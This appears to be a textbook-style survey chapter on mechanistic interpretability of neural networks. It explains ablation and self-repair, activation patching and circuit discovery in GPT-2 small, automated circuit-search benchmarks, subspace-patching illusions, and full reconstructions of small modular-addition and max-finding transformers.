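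In GPT-2 small's name task, removing the three heads that mainly write the right name to the output lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected if some heads compensate when others are removed.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but if the features were interchangeable, the ratio would be above 1. A ratio below 1 suggests instead that the features depend on one another, or that the effect is close to its limit.

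*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses the problem of spare parts in its standard for a good account of a network. On any given input, a researcher should be able to remove any combination of the parts classed as unimportant, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An account that classed both A and B as unimportant because the network can do without either one would fail, since removing both changes the output. However, checking every combination is infeasible.

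### Self-repair

Language models often compensate for an ablation within the same run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the fall in that logit after resampling ablation. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

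McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, and late MLP layers, which normally push that logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their shares changed with the depth of the ablated layer, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs. Dropout, which randomly disables parts during training, can't be the cause, because DeepMind trained this model without it.

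Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same thing in single attention heads, using ordinary text from the training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many late heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a head raised the logit.

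Some of this repair is a by-product of the rescaling before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If $D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

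$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times D$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other part did anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling restores roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, a figure they treat as a rough indication. Zeroing disturbs the scale most, and for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, it could raise the correct logit even where the head had been raising it.

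Repair can also come from neurons that partly cancel what earlier parts write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often did much of the repair, but they were different neurons from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from later parts that were already working against the ablated part and stop when it is removed. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then gradually moved the core's activation from its value on one statement to its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. The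 later parts' contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on when the core fails should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those worked against it.

Their scale also shows how little control a standard ablation gives. On this scale, 1 means the core is intact, 0 means it favours neither answer, and −1 means it has the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves the neuron from 1 to −3 on the scale. This reverses the signal and triples its strength, although the researcher meant to remove it.

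Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. But the experiments differ, because swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the stream the way removing a value does. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and chose later parts whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood, so other tasks may give different results.

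Models do not always compensate for an ablation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit that distinguishes living things from inanimate ones, then searching again with the same method. The search found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed a more diffuse one.

Self-repair matters most when someone wants to explain a particular output. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit of "Austin", it did so even if other parts would have compensated for its removal. Ablation instead measures what would have happened without the head. Rushing and Nanda think the practical damage is often limited, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Borderline parts are more likely to be misjudged.

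### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean ablation with a large effect can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 family processor used in early Atari consoles. In a simulation, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed for only one game.

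The experiment shows that each of these transistors is needed to start Donkey Kong but not the other two games. It doesn't show that the transistor's function has anything to do with Donkey Kong. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it relies on an operation that the damage has disrupted, so a fourth game might well fail too. Jonas and Kording note that the experiment could have been more informative if the processor had performed a single mathematical operation repeatedly.

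One reply is that removing parts one at a time was a poor way to use such an accessible system. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises the assumption that enough single removals will eventually reveal a system's causes, since its elements depend on one another. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every neuron's response in a neural network to as many inputs as they like, and McGrath and colleagues add that long chains of interventions are quick to run. Researchers can therefore remove several parts together, change an activation gradually, or compare prompts that differ in one word.

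This reply addresses the experiment better than the broader worry. Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their simulated chip, but they lacked tasks that separated one operation from another. Yavuz's twelve neurons show that the same mistake is possible in a language model. They passed the random-neuron control, and zeroing them also hurt performance on new capital questions, so a researcher could easily have concluded that they store capitals. Replacing their values with those from other questions showed that this conclusion would have been wrong.

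A part can also be needed for an output without computing it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She has learned that the display needs the card, but not how the computer produces a picture. In the Dallas prompt, an MLP layer might compute "Texas" at the word "Dallas", and an attention head might then copy it to the final word. If the model has no other route to "Austin", removing either one destroys the answer, so the two ablations look the same. But if a probe can already read "Texas" from the head's input, the head is probably just moving the state's name, and the researcher can look for its source in earlier layers.

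## Activation patching and circuits: finding the parts that carry the answer

Activation patching, which the first section introduced with the capitals of France and Germany, overwrites a part's activation with its value from a second, nearly identical prompt, so that only one chosen piece of information changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and store its activations.
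2. Run it on a contrasting prompt that names Oakland instead, and record the output.
3. Run the contrasting prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one attention head's output at the last word, with the stored value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The usual measure is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose this difference $d$ is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the contrasting prompt and 2.0 in the patched run. The patch has restored three quarters of the difference between the prompts:

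$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{contrast}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{contrast}}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.75$$

The head isn't necessarily responsible for 75% of the answer "Austin", because the shares restored by patching different parts can add up to more than 100%. Patching in the embedding of "Dallas" would restore 100%, since it turns one prompt into the other, and each part that later passes the information along could also restore a large share.

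The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A contrasting prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark. An Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that register the language, but may miss factual recall if the model recalls the fact the same way in both languages.

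### Patching in, patching out and single paths

The Dallas experiment patches the answer in, to test whether one clean activation is enough to bring "Austin" back. A researcher can also patch the answer out by inserting an activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, which tests whether the answer depends on that part having its clean value. (The literature calls these denoising and noising. The second is resampling ablation with a carefully chosen prompt.)

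Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in and patching out can give different results. If either of two parts is enough for the answer, patching out one at a time misses both, as any single ablation would, while patching in finds both. If the answer requires both parts, patching in one at a time finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other with its contrasting value.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The contrasting prompt consists of random words. Patching out shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words. Patching in finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean output is not enough, because the second word is no longer "Peace", but the neuron's clean activation already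 includes the head's effect. A successful patch can therefore show where information has arrived without showing where the model computed it.

Overwriting a component's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen recipients, and the rest receive the original value. This can distinguish two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or partly cancels its signal. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

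### What makes a set of parts a circuit

Researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges connect one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour. They test it by running the network with everything outside the circuit ablated.

Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference that the circuit $C$ produces in this test, $m(M)$ that of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every part ablated. $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these formulas:

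$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does everything the model does, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. Confusingly, a lower completeness score is better. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one route has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, because the other route still works when the circuit is removed.

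A circuit must also be minimal, or the whole network would count as a perfect circuit. Minimality requires every node to make a difference. Removing a node from a circuit that contains both routes may change nothing, so the definition allows the researcher to remove some other set of nodes $K$ first. A node $v$ passes if, for some choice of $K$, removing $v$ as well has a large effect:

$$\big|\, m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K) \,\big|$$

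### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced these three criteria, with slightly different formulas, to check its account of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

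A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts that carry it out by working backwards from the output, using path patching to find heads that directly affected the logits, then heads that affected those, and so on. Their contrasting sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

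| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Use the previous token heads' record to produce a similar signal |
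| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" (the subject, or S) |
| Name mover heads | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The last word | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | The last word | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

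Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. To check that the three name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on, they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with the names in different positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large, so these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is rather than which name it is.

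The full circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with their averages over the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left every MLP layer intact. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads alone don't account for the whole computation.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over much of the name movers' role. Four of them normally behave much like weaker name movers, but others behave differently, such as by attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused this redundancy, though McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

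Backup heads make it harder to say what belongs in the circuit. A smaller circuit without them or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed when the name movers were removed, while the full model still worked. Wang and colleagues check for such cases with a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the remaining logit differences. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

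Their account did predict a failure. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a similar sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. At each connection, it replaces the value the earlier component sends to the later one with the value from a contrasting prompt. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold,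 ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of them for the "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Those 68 included all five types of component that people had found by hand. ACDC only locates the parts, so a person still has to work out what they do. It is also slow, because testing each edge requires running the model again.

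Attribution patching avoids these repeated runs by using gradients. A backward pass through the network calculates how much the logit difference $m$ would change for a tiny change in each activation. If an activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of patching it out is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge at once. But the formula assumes that the gradient is constant between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose a neuron turns negative inputs into zero, passes positive ones on unchanged, and adds the result to the logit difference. Its input is 2 on the clean prompt and −3 on the contrasting one. Activation patching lowers its output from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The gradient at 2 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of −5.

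Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 1 for two fifths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is $0.4 \times (-5) = -2$, which is exact. The amount of computation grows with the number of points, which is typically five or ten.

In real networks, the plain estimates can be poor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that on one code-completion task they explained only about 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because choosing a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on measuring each one accurately. A newer method, *RelP* (2025), came closer to real patching in its tests, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It needs only one backward pass,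 in which it treats the network's non-linear steps as multiplications by fixed numbers.

Another approach learns a mask, which assigns each edge a number for how much of it to keep. Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one such method found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those found by ACDC or attribution patching, with less than half as many edges. It also reports that the method worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

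### Results on a common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares search methods on the same models, tasks and contrasting prompts. It measures faithfulness, using the formula above, for circuits that range from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit a method finds with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

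The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far its behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. A circuit may outperform the model it came from. For example, leaving out the negative name movers can raise the logit of the right name, which improves CPR but can worsen CMD.

The CMD scores below come from *MIB* and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an open competition that used the benchmark.

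| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients with stricter edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

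Exact patching measures what the other methods estimate, yet it did much worse than they did on Qwen. *MIB* gives two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together. Circuits made of whole components also scored poorly, because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

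Among the original baselines, integrated gradients applied to the inputs did best on average. The last two rows of the table are competition entries. One averages the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. The other recalculates the scores on resampled data and discards edges whose estimated effect switches between helping and hurting. Neither is best in every case, and the latter scored 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.14. Since then, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) has matched the gradient methods with a different approach, and Arora and colleagues, who build circuits from individual neurons, report that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

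*CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse these rankings of the methods, and Geng and colleagues question whether the scores show which of two circuits is better.

### MechRL: learning how to prune

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single neural network, called a policy, to prune circuits across behaviours. The policy's inputs are the edges of GPT-2 small, their estimated importance and the current circuit's faithfulness. At each step it removes a batch of edges, removes all of a component's remaining outgoing edges, or stops. Its reward increases as the circuit gets smaller and decreases if faithfulness falls below a target. Because 32,000 edges are too many to choose from, integrated gradients are first used to narrow them to 3,000.

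Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four versions each of the name task, the greater-than task and a code-completion task), then froze it and applied it to seven new ones, including subject-verb agreement and simple syllogisms. Its circuits for the new behaviours had a faithfulness of 0.83 to nearly 1, measured by comparing the full next-token probabilities, not just two logits. Where earlier studies had identified components for a behaviour, the circuits contained most or all of them. Brief further training on each new behaviour generally improved the circuits. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges, which suggests that the original policy had learned something reusable about pruning.

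ACDC still found smaller circuits. The table shows the number of edges in circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 and, in brackets, the number of forward passes each search took. The policy's result for subject-verb agreement includes the further training, but its number of passes excludes those used in that training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Integrated gradients, greedy selection | MechRL policy |
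|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 (2,539) |

The policy takes less compute to run than ACDC, but training it took about 600,000 forward passes. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per behaviour across the ten that Khadka compared, so the policy would have to be used on roughly a hundred new behaviours to make up for its training. Even that assumes users accept its circuits without further training, which takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour. MechRL therefore provides evidence that pruning skill can transfer between behaviours, but for now it isn't a better search method. The policy also doesn't simply follow the importance scores it receives. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by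 ranking alone, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

So far, each patch has replaced the whole output of a component or connection. But a network may store a property along one direction that cuts across many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. If $h$ and $h'$ are a component's activations on two prompts, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

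$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

This replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with that of $h'$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Researchers often find $v$ by training it to have the desired effect on the output, a method called distributed alignment search.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the network wasn't using. Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the answer. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

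Suppose the input is 1, so the units are $(1, 0, 1)$, and we patch from a run with input 5, where they are $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the first two units entirely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output is still 1. If we instead patch only along the direction halfway between those two units, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, we get $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the patch adds half of the disconnected unit's difference to the dormant unit. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output, although in normal use they contribute nothing.

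Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer to carry information about which name came first, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

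| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

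Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these effects as real facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along disconnected directions too, so a good direction may well include a disconnected part. In the tiny network, the third unit's direction does carry the answer, but they calculate that removing its disconnected part cuts the patch's effect by 80%, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

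But their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The same correction also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between faithful and misleading directions there artificial, because rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles.

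Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed which name the model chose in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts usually contribute to an answer, so a part matters if patching it consistently removes half of the model's preference, even if that patch rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

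The dispute is partly about what a patch should show. A direction that works is useful for controlling the model even if it relies on a dormant pathway. For explaining why the model chose "Mary", the result of patching the whole MLP layer matters more, because it shows that the layer's natural response to the changed names did not carry the difference. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

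Patching the whole activation at the same place is therefore an important check. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the validated direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole activation, so training a direction for its effect can exaggerate a real result as well as create a false one. Checking that the edit is no larger than natural differences between prompts won't catch this problem, because a patch along a single direction never exceeds the full difference. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) guards against it by patching only in the residual stream, which information cannot bypass, and by choosing directions that are independent of one another rather than directions that have a large effect on the output.

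## Complete reconstructions of small networks

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads with identified roles, but the analysis left the model's MLP layers intact and did not explain them. A complete reconstruction would explain every step from the input to the logits, precisely enough for a person to work out the network's answer by hand. Researchers have come close to this for small networks trained on a single task.

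### Adding by turning a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

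The network represents each number as a position on a dial with 113 marks. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits $k \times a$ marks around the dial. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, multiples of 113 drop out. At $k = 14$, the number 50 is 700 marks around, which is six full turns and 22 marks, and 80 is 1,120 marks around, which is nine full turns and 103 marks. The remainders, 22 and 103, add up to 125 marks, or one full turn and 12 marks. The answer, 17, is at the same place, because 14 × 17 = 238 is two full turns and 12 marks.

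The network does this with sines and cosines. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and let $\theta_a = w_k a$ be the angle of the number $a$ at frequency $k$. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for a few frequencies. The attention and MLP layers multiply these and combine the products to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$
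$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The output weights then compare this angle with that of each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

For a given $c$, $\cos\theta_c$ and $\sin\theta_c$ are constants, so the network can store them in its weights, and this step is just a weighted sum. Adding up the frequencies, each with some weight $\alpha_k$, gives the logit:

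$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For $c = 17$, $a + b - c$ is exactly 113, so every term is at its maximum. The network needs several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At $k = 14$, for example, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for 50 + 80 if all five have a weight of 1.

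| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights when they split the embedding into sine and cosine waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had sizeable components, and the later layers use five of those six. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits reduces almost exactly to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the MLP's activations follow the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, which explains 93% to 98% of their variance. The formula for the logits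 explains 95% of the variance in the network's actual logits.

The researchers then removed frequencies from the logits and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. When they instead erased the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

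The 70% improvement is strong evidence that the five frequencies produce the right answers and that everything else made the answers slightly worse. It also shows that the formula isn't an exact copy of the network, since the formula is a little better at addition.

The reconstruction also helped explain grokking, a pattern in which the network first memorised its training pairs and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only thousands of training steps later. By tracking the key frequencies separately, Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric algorithm had formed gradually before this rise. Accuracy rose when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

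One step was still missing. The MLP's output contains the products of sines and cosines, but its neurons can only take weighted sums and turn negative results into zero (a function called ReLU), and it wasn't clear how they multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, solved this for networks with fixed attention, which use a somewhat different algorithm. There the MLP receives a wave with the angle $w(a+b)/2$ and has to double the angle. Each neuron shifts the wave by its own offset $\phi$, and its output weights have an offset of almost exactly $2\phi$. Because the offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve:

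$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Yip and colleagues also used the weights to calculate how far the neurons' sum could differ from the integral without running the network on every pair of numbers.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) also tests the original account, by writing it as a sequence of steps and checking them against formal axioms.

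### Proof as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to.

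A proof doesn't have to involve any understanding. One can simply run the network on all 16.8 million inputs and count the right answers, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger networks. A shorter proof has to use facts about the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst, so Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most damage. (This is the reverse of optimal ablation.)

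The length of a proof therefore measures how much checking the account saves, and the bound measures how much of the network's accuracy the account justifies. Both matter because a very short proof can always establish the trivial bound that accuracy is at least 0%. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
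|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tries every input) | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| The separate paths through the network | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| The full account of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the more complicated ones. The third also relies on the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The last column gives the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. For the first proof, these are 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

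When proofs were the same length, networks that matched the simple description of attention more closely had tighter bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this kind of test to compare competing explanations of networks trained on generalisations of addition, such as combining rearrangements of four objects. The paper's own explanation is more complete and gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

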